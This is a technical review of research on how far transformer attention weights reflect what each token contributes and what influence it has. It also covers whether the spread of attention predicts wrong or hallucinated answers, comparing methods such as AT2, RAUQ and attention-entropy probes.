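Averaging attention over many heads can hide what each head does, but even a single head's weights only partly describe what it does. For one token in one head, the attention weight, the contribution and the causal influence are different quantities. The attention weight is the token's share in the head's average. The contribution is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream because of that token, which is the attention weight times the token's value vector after the output matrix has transformed it. The causal influence is how much the model's output changes when someone removes the token or stops the head from attending to it.

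Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1. If A's transformed value vector has a length of 0.1 and B's has a length of 5, A contributes a vector of length 0.09 and B contributes one of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long even though B has a ninth of A's weight.

The effect on the output also depends on where the vectors point. Imagine a direction u in the residual stream that raises the score of the answer "yes" by one point per unit of length. B's contribution raises that score by 0.5 if it points along u, lowers it by 0.5 if it points the opposite way, and leaves it unchanged if it is at right angles to u. Leaving aside the normalisation before the output, the direct effect of token j on the score is

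effectⱼ = αⱼ × (f(xⱼ) · u),

where αⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the transformed value vector. The second factor is the effect per unit of weight. It can be positive, negative or zero, whereas a softmax weight is always positive. The formula covers only the direct route to the output. Later layers also read the contribution, and they can strengthen it, ignore it or cancel it.

### The length of the vectors

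Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector, |αf(x)|, instead of the weight α alone. They tried this on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. On average, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) within a head was 22% of its mean, so equal weights often produced unequal contributions.

The difference was greatest for the separator token that BERT's input format places after each paragraph. Many heads give this token a very large weight, but its vectors tend to be short where its weight is large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separators' measured contribution was small, which fits the idea that they serve as attention sinks.

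BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words through their vectors rather than their attention weights. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. Frequency rank was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06), so a heat map of the weights would not show this effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English, used its attention to match English words with German ones, and measured the error rate against a reference alignment. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the longest weighted vector gave an error rate of 25.0, compared with 29.8 for choosing the word with the largest attention weight. A standard word-alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4.

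The choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of measure. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 60.4 for vector lengths and 68.5 for weights. The best layer was an early one, whose attention matched the English word the model had just read. Later layers tended to attend to the German counterpart of the word the model was about to write. With either measure, someone who expected every layer to show the source of the next word would misread the early layers.

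Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. Two contributions of length 0.5 that point in opposite directions cancel out, although each looks substantial by itself.

### Different weights with the same output

A head's output often does not determine its attention weights. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are single numbers, 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give an output of 0.8, and so do weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Both sets are positive and sum to one. Later layers receive only the 0.8, so the model's final output is the same too.

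Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can produce the same output whenever a text has enough tokens. A head in BERT has value vectors with 64 entries, so keeping its output the same puts at most 64 conditions on the weights, and requiring them to sum to one adds another. A text of 128 tokens has 128 weights, which leaves at least 63 independent directions in which they can change without affecting the output. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. There can be very little room for such changes when nearly all the weight is on one token.

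To deal with this, Brunner and colleagues split the weights into a part that affects the output, which they call "effective attention", and a part that cancels out. In the small example, the effective weights are 0, 0.16 and 0.32, which still give an output of 0.8. The first token's weight falls from 0.5 to 0 because its value is zero. In BERT, the effective weights were identical to the raw ones for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged from them as texts got longer. The raw weights peaked on separator tokens in the middle layers, but the effective weights did not.

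Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are not probabilities. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another way to make the weights unique while keeping them a probability distribution. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) instead uses a stricter definition of uniqueness, which counts an alternative set of weights only if the head's own computation could have produced it. This restriction resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to adversarial weights that no trained model had computed.

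The two sets of weights in the example produce the same output, but removing the third token's contribution lowers that output by 0.6 under the first set (0.3 × 2) and by only 0.2 under the second (0.1 × 2). The weights a head actually computed therefore affect what would happen if the input changed. The proof shows that the weights can't be uniquely recovered from the output, which is a weaker claim than that they are arbitrary.

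### Attention that lowers a word's probability

Treating attention as support can be misleading, as head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small shows. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied this head on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

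Both the head's parameters and its behaviour support this. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. On real text, this was true in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

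L10H7 also contradicts the usual reading of sharp attention as a sign of confidence. It attends strongly to a word when the earlier layers confidently predict that word, and its output then makes the model less confident in it. Most heads in GPT-2 Small reduce the entropy of the next-token distribution, but L10H7 increases it. Removing the head's direct effect on the output turned the model from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues do not know whether better calibration is the reason such heads form or a side effect.

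If a copying head and a suppressing head each give "love" a weight of 0.8, their average weight is 0.8, even if their effects on the word's score cancel out. An average over heads therefore cannot show whether attention to a word made the model more or less likely to predict it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the input with the largest attention weight works against the prediction. They removed that input and counted a violation if the model's confidence in its original answer rose. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input. The table compares the weight alone with three measures that combine it with its gradient, which is how the prediction changes when the weight increases slightly.

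| Measure used to pick the top input | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The gradient helps because it estimates the effect per unit of weight, which the weight itself leaves out. Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector did not solve the problem, because a length, like a weight, is never negative. That product and the raw weight were the two worst measures in the study, each with a violation rate of about 40% on two of the image models.

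The test counts any rise in confidence as a violation, however small, so some violations may involve inputs that hardly mattered. Many of the models were also simpler than transformers, though violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers.

### When later layers hide the effect of an ablation

Ablation estimates how much a token or a head mattered by removing it and measuring the change. The estimate can be too low as well as too high, because later layers respond to the removal, an effect researchers call self-repair.

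McDougall and colleagues studied self-repair in GPT-2 Small on the kind of sentence that Li and Janson used, in which Mary gives something away and the model has to predict "John" rather than "Mary" as the recipient. Three heads do most of the copying of "John" to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, other heads made up for part of the loss. The suppression heads, which had been lowering the score of "John", lowered it less because there was less of a prediction to suppress. Some backup heads attended more to the name than they had while the main heads were copying it, and began to copy it to the output.

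Suppose the three copying heads raise the score of "John" relative to "Mary" by 3 points and the suppression heads lower it by 1, for a lead of 2. Ablating the copying heads removes their 3 points, but the suppression heads also stop lowering the score, and a backup head adds 1 point. The lead falls from 2 to 1, a drop of only a third of what the ablated heads had added. In the actual experiment, the two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

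Larger models seem to do this too. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic report signs of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to alter 3% to 10% of the model's heads to change its behaviour on a simple copying task. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, altering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suspect that when attention patterns are free to change, later heads start attending where the altered ones have stopped.

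Ablating a component while letting the rest of the model adjust shows what the model would do without it. Holding later attention fixed during the ablation comes closer to measuring what the component did on that particular run. A token can matter a lot by the second measure and little by the first. For example, if "waste" is removed from a negative film review, the model may rely on "dull" instead. So when a large weight goes with a small ablation effect, the weight may be misleading, or the model may have compensated by using other information.

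### Why a head attends where it does

Knowing what a head is responding to makes its weights easier to interpret. Kamath and colleagues developed a way to find out, which relies on an attention score being the product of a query and a key. They first break down the residual stream at each position into features, which are directions the model uses to represent things such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The score then becomes a sum with one term for every pairing of a query-side feature with a key-side feature. The largest terms show which pairings led the head to attend to a position.

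In one experiment, Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended and given the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Several heads attended to the correct option, 1945, mainly because a "correct answer" feature was active at that position. This feature drew attention in general, and more so when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Weakening it at the right option and adding it to a wrong one shifted the model's answer. Attention here reflects something like the model's judgement of which answer is correct, but that judgement is already present in the feature, and the weight also depends on what else the heads respond to and on the scores of every other position.

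In another case, the researchers told the model that a banana is yellow, or that it is red, and asked for a yes or no. With "yellow", one group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" and pushed the model towards "Yes". With "red", a different group did so and pushed it towards "No". Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer to "No". A strong weight on "banana" can therefore support either answer, depending on which head it comes from.

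The method explains the attention scores better than it explains the weights, because Kamath and colleagues still had to look by hand for reasons why a head did not attend elsewhere.

A correct account of what a head does can be hard to recognize from its attention pattern. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that attends to places that don't belong. In 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of the five was foreign, the head attended most from the country to the foreign city 98% of the time. In a text about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unremarkable "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had moved information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the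 weight fell to 0.08. The head was responding to the mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia, although the word "a" has nothing to do with either country.

### Learning how much to trust each head

So far, the evidence shows that weights need a correction that differs from head to head. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that a simple correction goes a long way. Their method, AT2, predicts how much removing part of a prompt would lower the probability of the model's response. The score for a piece of text is

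score = θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + … + θₕaₕ,

where aᵢ is the attention that head i pays to the piece while the model writes the response, and θᵢ is a learned coefficient for that head. The sum runs over every head in every layer.

For example, suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.6 and passage B a weight of 0.1, while another head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Plain averaging ranks B first, by 0.45 to 0.35. If the coefficients are 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, A scores 1.21 and B scores 0.28. Coefficients can also be negative, in which case a head's attention to a piece of text lowers that text's score.

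Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from ablations. They took 2,000 prompts and made 32 versions of each, in which every token of the context had a 50% chance of removal. They removed tokens by blocking attention to them in all layers and heads. They then trained the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the probability of the original response, on a transformed scale. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 ordinary runs of the model, but it only has to be done once per model.

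AT2 was tested on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three sets of questions about supplied texts. It was also used to trace a DeepSeek reasoning model's final responses back to its written reasoning. One test removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measured how far the probability of the response fell. Another compared predicted and actual effects over many random removals. On both tests, AT2 consistently beat gradients and average attention. It did about as well as a method that fits a separate model to each prompt using many new removals.

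Averaging attention across heads worked poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, but the same weights became reliable once each head had its own coefficient. The average had mixed useful information with attention from heads that had little bearing on the response. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a head's usefulness seems fairly stable across tasks. For each new prompt, the method takes less than half the time of a single run of the model, while methods based on fresh ablations need at least 32 runs for similar results.

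Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2's scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages mixed with irrelevant ones. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model again. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention or with 32 ablations per question.

AT2 learns to predict the effects of ablations, so it inherits their weaknesses. If a model can do without a passage because another one repeats it, the correct prediction for that passage is a small effect. AT2 also adds up the effects of separate pieces, so it cannot represent two passages that matter only together.

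Some heads have roles that make their weights especially informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention "retrieval heads", which other researchers identified in 2024 and which copy information directly from the context. Luger and colleagues give two examples from Haiku. One head finds the end of an earlier line that rhymes with the current one and copies the line break that followed it. Another finds relevant content, such as the correct option or the name of the next speaker in a dialogue, and copies it to the output. In both, the complicated part is deciding where to attend. The head nearly always does the same thing with the token it attends to, so a large weight is good evidence that the head is making that content more likely.

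### Attention between reasoning steps

Attention tracks influence less closely over long stretches of reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) examined 20 solutions to difficult maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging 144 sentences each. To measure how much a sentence mattered, they had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second group, they kept only the continuations that began with a different idea. They then compared the two groups' final answers and later steps.

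They also looked for heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which they call receiver heads. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to attend to the same sentences, usually ones that made a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. Calculations received little of their attention and affected the final answer less than plans and expressions of doubt did. Disabling receiver heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads.

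For individual sentences, however, the rank correlation between attention from receiver heads and the effect on later steps was only 0.22. With a correlation that low, attention is useful for finding types of sentences that tend to matter, but using it to choose the most important sentence in a particular solution would often give the wrong one.

Part of the problem may lie in the measures of influence. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The effects on individual later sentences had a correlation of only 0.20 with the effects found by rewriting the reasoning, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of this disagreement is expected, because blocking attention is meant to isolate a sentence's direct effect, while rewriting also includes the effects of everything that follows from it,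 and repeated sampling adds noise. But if the two interventions agree this loosely, we shouldn't expect attention to agree closely with both.

### Tracing relevance through the weights or the values

Researchers have also tried to estimate the effect of removing each word without actually removing it. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among that step's inputs. At an attention head, the researcher has to decide whether to assign part of the score to the attention weights or all of it to the values.

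*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both options in BERT models trained on film reviews. It measures how well each method's word scores correlate with the effect of leaving the word out. It also includes attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the value vectors.

| Method | Review sentences (SST) | Full reviews (IMDb) |
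|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Relevance divided between weights and values | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relevance through the values only | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On single sentences, the correlation more than doubled when the attention weights were treated as constants and only the values were followed. The benefit came mainly from the middle and later layers. It almost disappeared on full reviews, possibly because longer texts contain more words that carry the same information. Rollout was nearly useless on both, even though it uses the attention weights of every layer.

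Giving a weight its own share of the credit is also a problem, because a contribution is a product and there is no natural way to divide a product between its factors. The version that gives credit to the weights splits it equally at each multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. Setting any one of them to zero would remove the whole 24. In the experiments, small networks that computed the same function and differed only in the order of multiplication received different scores.

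### When a weight is a usable proxy

In the formula at the start of this section, a token's direct effect is its weight times its effect per unit of weight. Ranking tokens by weight gives the right order if the effect per unit of weight is positive and about the same for all of them. Copying heads come close to this. In a suppression head, the effect per unit is negative but fairly consistent, so the weights are informative once their sign is reversed. The weight on a no-op sink is almost uninformative because the sink's effect per unit is close to zero. AT2 estimates one such factor for each head, and how well it works suggests that heads are often consistent enough for this approximation to be reasonable.

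The approximation has to hold on the texts of interest, because a head may do different things on different inputs. Luger and colleagues found a head that connects the two halves of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a long word such as "interpretability", and successive line breaks. A researcher who had studied this head only on line breaks would misunderstand its attention to years. Researchers can check a head by ablating some of the tokens it attends to, on texts similar to those of interest, and seeing whether larger weights go with larger effects. The attended position should also still mainly represent its own word, which is more likely in early layers and for longer units such as whole passages.

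If a head or a set of coefficients passes this check, using its weights to shortlist the parts of a prompt that probably mattered takes little compute. The top few can then be tested by ablation, ideally together as well as separately, in case one part compensates when another is removed.

Even if attention weights are a good proxy for influence, they need not be higher for evidence that supports the model's answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog" as the next word. The model would probably attend to the evidence for both, and its attention weights at that step would be the same whichever word it then wrote.

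## Whether the spread of attention predicts correct answers

If attention tends to be more spread out when a model's answer is wrong, developers could flag answers with spread-out attention for someone to check, even without knowing what the weights mean. Whether spread predicts errors is also easier to test than whether sharp attention is confidence. Researchers collect a model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, and use AUROC to measure how well some measure of spread separates the two groups. Measuring spread takes little extra computation because the model already computes its attention weights.

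### Spread as sensitivity to further training

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, propose a reason to expect such a link. Their measure, HeadEntropy, starts from how far a head's weights would move if its scores changed slightly. Raising the score of token i by a small amount raises its weight by wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) times that amount. For weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, these rates are 0.223, 0.185 and 0.082. Their sum is the trace of the softmax Jacobian, the matrix that lists how every weight responds to every score:

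trace = w₁(1 − w₁) + … + wₙ(1 − wₙ) = 1 − (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The second form follows because the weights add up to one. In the example, the trace is 0.49. Sharper weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 give 0.23, three equal weights give 0.67, and a head with all its weight on one token gives zero. Calculating the trace requires only the weights, not the training data or a backward pass.

Ostmeier and colleagues reason that a correct answer depends on associations that training has reinforced. The heads that carry these associations should have settled into patterns that further training would barely change, so their trace should be low. A high trace would suggest that the answer has little support in the training data. In their example, a parent asks about giving aspirin to a feverish child who weighs 24 kg. They say the model attends sharply to the weight when calculating a dose, because such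 calculations are common in training texts. But its attention stays diffuse where it should link the weight to the danger of aspirin for children, and the model recommends half a tablet.

They tested part of this idea on five checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model whose developers released versions from different stages of training. At each checkpoint, the model read 1,000 quiz questions together with their correct answers. For each transition between checkpoints, the team labeled the 10% of questions whose correct answers gained the most probability "learned" and the bottom 10% "unlearned", and used the rest for comparison. The trace fell more on the learned questions than on the comparison group at all four transitions, by 0.0035 on average. On the unlearned questions, it changed about the same way as in the comparison group.

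So learning an answer seems to go with slightly sharper attention. But the test follows the same question over time, whereas an error detector has to compare different questions at one moment, and their spread can differ for many other reasons. A low trace also doesn't necessarily mean that a head has finished training. A head with very large scores has extremely small gradients, so training can hardly change its pattern, whether that pattern is good or bad. The almost idle head from earlier, with weights of 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, has a trace of only 0.10 because it attends to the sink. Ostmeier and colleagues describe the link to training as a motivation, and they did not measure the gradient that reaches the head, which also affects the size of a real update.

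### The average over all heads

In its simplest form, HeadEntropy averages the trace over all tokens and heads, and predicts that answers with a higher average are more likely to be wrong, without fitting anything to data. Ostmeier and colleagues tested it on five models and five datasets: quiz questions (TriviaQA), questions that draw on several passages (HotpotQA), medical multiple choice (MedMCQA), claims to check against evidence (FEVER) and competition mathematics (MATH). Its mean AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.646 for token entropy (the spread of the model's output probabilities) and 0.655 for asking the model how certain it was.

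The advantage depends heavily on the model.

| Model | HeadEntropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 |

On Llama, average attention spread predicts correct answers barely better than guessing, while the output probabilities predict them better than on any other model in the study. Llama is also the only one of the five models that answers without writing out its reasoning first. Ostmeier and colleagues do not settle why Llama's results differ.

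Response length may explain part of the 0.8 on the Qwen models. The researchers limited each response to 768 tokens, and they removed responses that hit the limit from the training data but not from the evaluation data. A cut-off response will usually count as wrong, and its attention will tend to be flat because attention flattens as text gets longer. The smallest Qwen model averaged 519 tokens of reasoning on the medical questions, so some of its responses probably hit the limit. The study's ablations vary the classifier, the amount of training data, the way of pooling tokens and the sampling temperature, but not the length of the text, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.8 comes from attention that is flatter than the length would predict.

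Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, using logistic regression with one coefficient per head. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it had a mean AUROC of 0.867, about the same as the 0.868 of a probe on the model's hidden states (its residual-stream vectors). On datasets it had not seen, its AUROC fell to about 0.74, no better than the plain average over heads. The paper gives the hidden-state probe's AUROC on new datasets as 0.739 in the main text but 0.62 in the appendix.

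The probe also worked on Llama, with AUROCs of 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.858 on HotpotQA. Some of Llama's heads must therefore carry information about correctness that averaging hides, either because most heads are uninformative or because spread-out attention goes with errors in some heads and with correct answers in others. A probe can handle both cases because it has a separate weight, positive or negative, for each head. For the same reason, its success is not evidence for the original hypothesis that spread-out attention goes with errors.

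### Distance from uniform attention

A second study relied on a probe from the start. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) measured how far each head's weights are from equal weights. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which works out as

divergence = ln n − H,

where n is the number of tokens and H is the entropy of the weights. For 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 it is 1.10 − 0.83 = 0.27 nats. Averaging over the answer's tokens gives one number per head, and a logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct.

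The AUROCs for three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters were about 0.84 on TriviaQA, 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they ranged from 0.77 to 0.95. The probe's probabilities were well calibrated on TriviaQA, where they were off by about 6 percentage points on average, but they were off by 20 to 22 points on TruthfulQA. For two of the three models, the probe ranked answers best on TruthfulQA, even though its probabilities were least trustworthy there, but that dataset had only 272 questions per run.

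Since the divergence contains ln n, it depends on length. A head with all its weight on one token has a divergence of 2.3 nats among 10 tokens and 6.9 among 1,000. To check for such effects, van Dijk used simple properties of the text to predict correctness on TriviaQA. Prompt length had an AUROC of 0.44, the number of digits 0.48 and answer length 0.36. Van Dijk treats all of these as close to chance or weakly reversed. But reversing the last prediction, so that shorter answers are expected to be correct, gives an AUROC of 0.64, about as good as token entropy in the HeadEntropy study. The attention probe did much better, at 0.84 to 0.86, so length cannot explain the whole result. It may explain some of it, because van Dijk tested each property alone and did not measure what attention adds once the length is known.

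To test whether a few heads carry the signal, van Dijk dropped the 50 heads with the largest coefficients, and the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. Van Dijk apparently removed these heads only from the probe's input, not from the language model. The result therefore shows that the information is spread redundantly over many heads, but not whether the model needs those 50 to answer correctly. The heads that the probe selected also varied, with none appearing on all four datasets or in all three models.

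The probe reached an AUROC of 0.77 using only attention over the prompt, before the model had written anything. Van Dijk connects this with ambiguous prompts. Alternatively, the probe may be detecting kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong, which it could do without any sign of doubt about the particular question.

### Attention to the preceding token

A head can also change where it attends without changing how spread out its attention is overall. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) report that some heads normally give a large weight to the preceding token, and that this weight often drops when the model makes something up. Asked what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII, Llama 3.1 8B said a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 gave the preceding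 token a large weight throughout the answer except at "falcon", where the weight fell sharply.

Their method, RAUQ, picks one head in each layer, the one with the highest average attention to the preceding token in the answer at hand. It then gives every token a confidence that combines the token's output probability pᵢ with the confidence of the token before it:

cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁,

where aᵢ is the selected head's attention to the preceding token and α is 0.2 for models without instruction tuning. The first token's confidence is simply its probability. Suppose a model writes three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and the head's attention is 0.8 at the second token. The second token's confidence is 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76. If attention stays at 0.8, the third token gets 0.66, but if it drops to 0.2 the third token gets only 0.30, even though its output probability is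 the same. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of these values over the answer and takes the highest result among the middle layers.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations. They mostly report the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most uncertain ones. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding in the best possible order scores 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413. An earlier measure based on attention alone averaged 0.069, or 0.144 after they restricted it to the answer's tokens and the selected heads. Attention alone was thus a weak signal, and most of RAUQ's performance depends on combining it with probabilities.

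Vazhentsev and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers RAUQ rated as most certain were common misbeliefs. If a false claim appears often in a model's training data, the model can produce it with high probabilities and normal attention patterns.

### Answers with and without supplied evidence

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested one measure of spread on four datasets and got very different results. The measure was the entropy of attention from the last token of the answer, averaged over the heads of a layer. Aiersilan used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, compressed to fit on a single consumer graphics card. Each dataset had 400 items, about half true and half false. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the three models and, for comparison, the range for a linear probe on the hidden states of the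 best layer.

| Dataset | Attention entropy | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions with a supporting passage | 0.866–0.941 | 0.997–0.998 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.489–0.603 | 0.904–0.915 |
| FEVER, claims about Wikipedia topics | 0.580–0.686 | 0.921–0.960 |
| Simple statements about capitals, elements, authors and planets | 0.639–0.774 | 0.998–1.000 |

Attention entropy did well only when the prompt contained evidence for the answer. Aiersilan measured it in the first, middle and last layers and reports the best of the three, so even the lower figures somewhat overstate its performance. The probe was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, so comparing it with an untrained average is uneven, but the gap is large.

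On HaluEval, the best layer was the first in all three models, so the entropy is unlikely to reflect a judgement about the answer. No attention head has moved information between positions before the first layer, so a head there can react to whether the last word of the answer also appears in the passage, but hardly to whether the whole answer is true. This fits Aiersilan's explanation that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. The difference could also come partly from style or length, since language models wrote HaluEval's false answers and the main analysis does not control for either.

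The answers in this study came from the datasets, and the models only read them. A model that reads "The capital of France is Berlin" may react to the error internally even though it would never have produced that sentence. The experiment therefore measures how well a model's reaction to a text separates true text from false, not whether the model is unsure of its own answer. Methods that sample several new answers and compare them scored close to 0.5 here because they do not use the supplied answer.

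Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, found a similar divide with answers that the models wrote themselves. They separated errors that contradict the prompt from errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, if a passage states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer counts as an error because it contradicts the prompt, even though 1998 is the true date. A version of RAUQ that averages attention over the prompt's tokens worked better for errors that contradict the prompt, while comparing sampled answers worked better for gaps in knowledge.

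Hajji and colleagues also averaged a head's attention over all earlier tokens in the prompt and answer. Because softmax weights sum to one, this average is one divided by the number of earlier tokens if we ignore a token's attention to itself, so it mainly measures the length of the text.

### Signals that fail on new datasets

Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., 2024) is designed to detect errors that contradict the prompt, using attention weights. For each head, it compares the attention on the supplied text with the attention on the words the model has just written, and a trained classifier combines these comparisons. The idea is that a model is more likely to generate false information when it puts less attention on the supplied text.

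When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained this classifier on the same dataset they tested it on, its average prediction rejection ratio was 0.495, better than RAUQ's 0.432. When they trained it on the other datasets instead, the ratio fell to 0.166. RAUQ needs no training, so its result did not change. SAPLMA, a well-known probe that uses hidden states instead of attention, also fell, from 0.316 to 0.027, so the problem is not specific to attention.

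The relationship between attention and correctness also reverses between tasks for the untrained version of Lookback Lens. Ostmeier and colleagues treated more attention to the context as a sign of a correct answer and found an AUROC of 0.719 on TriviaQA. The same rule scored 0.376 on competition mathematics, where more attention to the context went with wrong answers. Someone solving a long problem has good reason to look at the last few lines of working instead of the question, so the attention pattern that goes with correct answers probably depends on the task.

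### Flat attention, sharp attention and errors

The studies disagree on the direction of the effect. Ostmeier and colleagues predict that wrong answers come with flatter attention, and on average they do. Aiersilan assumes the same. But van Dijk compared the most concentrated attention within each answer and found more extreme values in wrong answers. That paper's hypothesis allows for both patterns, since a model might spread its attention evenly because it has not identified the relevant tokens, or concentrate it on a misleading one. Neither pattern could therefore refute the hypothesis, and a probe that learns the signs of its coefficients from the data does not test it.

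More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, trained a logistic regression to predict wrong answers to maths problems from several features of attention. A high maximum entropy during a solution predicted a wrong answer, while a high mean entropy was associated with a correct one. These coefficients are hard to interpret because the mean and the maximum tend to rise together, and a regression can give two related features opposite signs simply because the difference between them is predictive.

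These findings do not strictly contradict each other, because an answer can have flat attention on average and a few points where it is very sharp. Length also complicates the comparison, because wrong answers in van Dijk's data tended to be longer, and a longer answer has more chances to include an extremely high or low value. A developer who wants to use attention spread as a warning sign would therefore have to check, for each model, task and measure, whether wrong answers tend to have high or low values.

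### What attention adds to output probabilities

Attention is of practical use mainly if it reveals errors that the model's output probabilities miss.

More and Pawar compared output probabilities with attention as predictors of correct answers in small Qwen2.5 models. One classifier used the mean and maximum entropy of the output distribution and the probability of the whole solution. The other used similar summaries of attention, plus how much the average attention entropy varies from layer to layer.

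| Test | Output features | Attention features |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| Competition maths, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.626 | 0.675 |
| Competition maths, 3 billion parameters | 0.582 | 0.658 |

Attention did better by 0.009 to 0.076, and in the last test a classifier with both sets of features did best. This is some evidence that attention contains information that the output probabilities lack. However, the output features were weak, the last test had only 254 problems, and neither classifier received solution length as a separate feature. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and both the average and the maximum of attention entropy depend on length, so attention may have done better because it reflects length more closely than the output features do. All three comparisons also depend on a trained classifier, although More and Pawar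 describe the measure as needing no training.

RAUQ's gain over plain probabilities is also small when measured by AUROC. Its mean over four models and three types of task was 0.716, against 0.710 for perplexity, which uses only the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. In an ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, however, removing the attention weight from RAUQ's formula lowered the prediction rejection ratio from 0.413 to 0.330, so the weight does help. Other weights may work almost as well, since replacing attention with scores from a gradient-based method lowered the result by only 0.4%.

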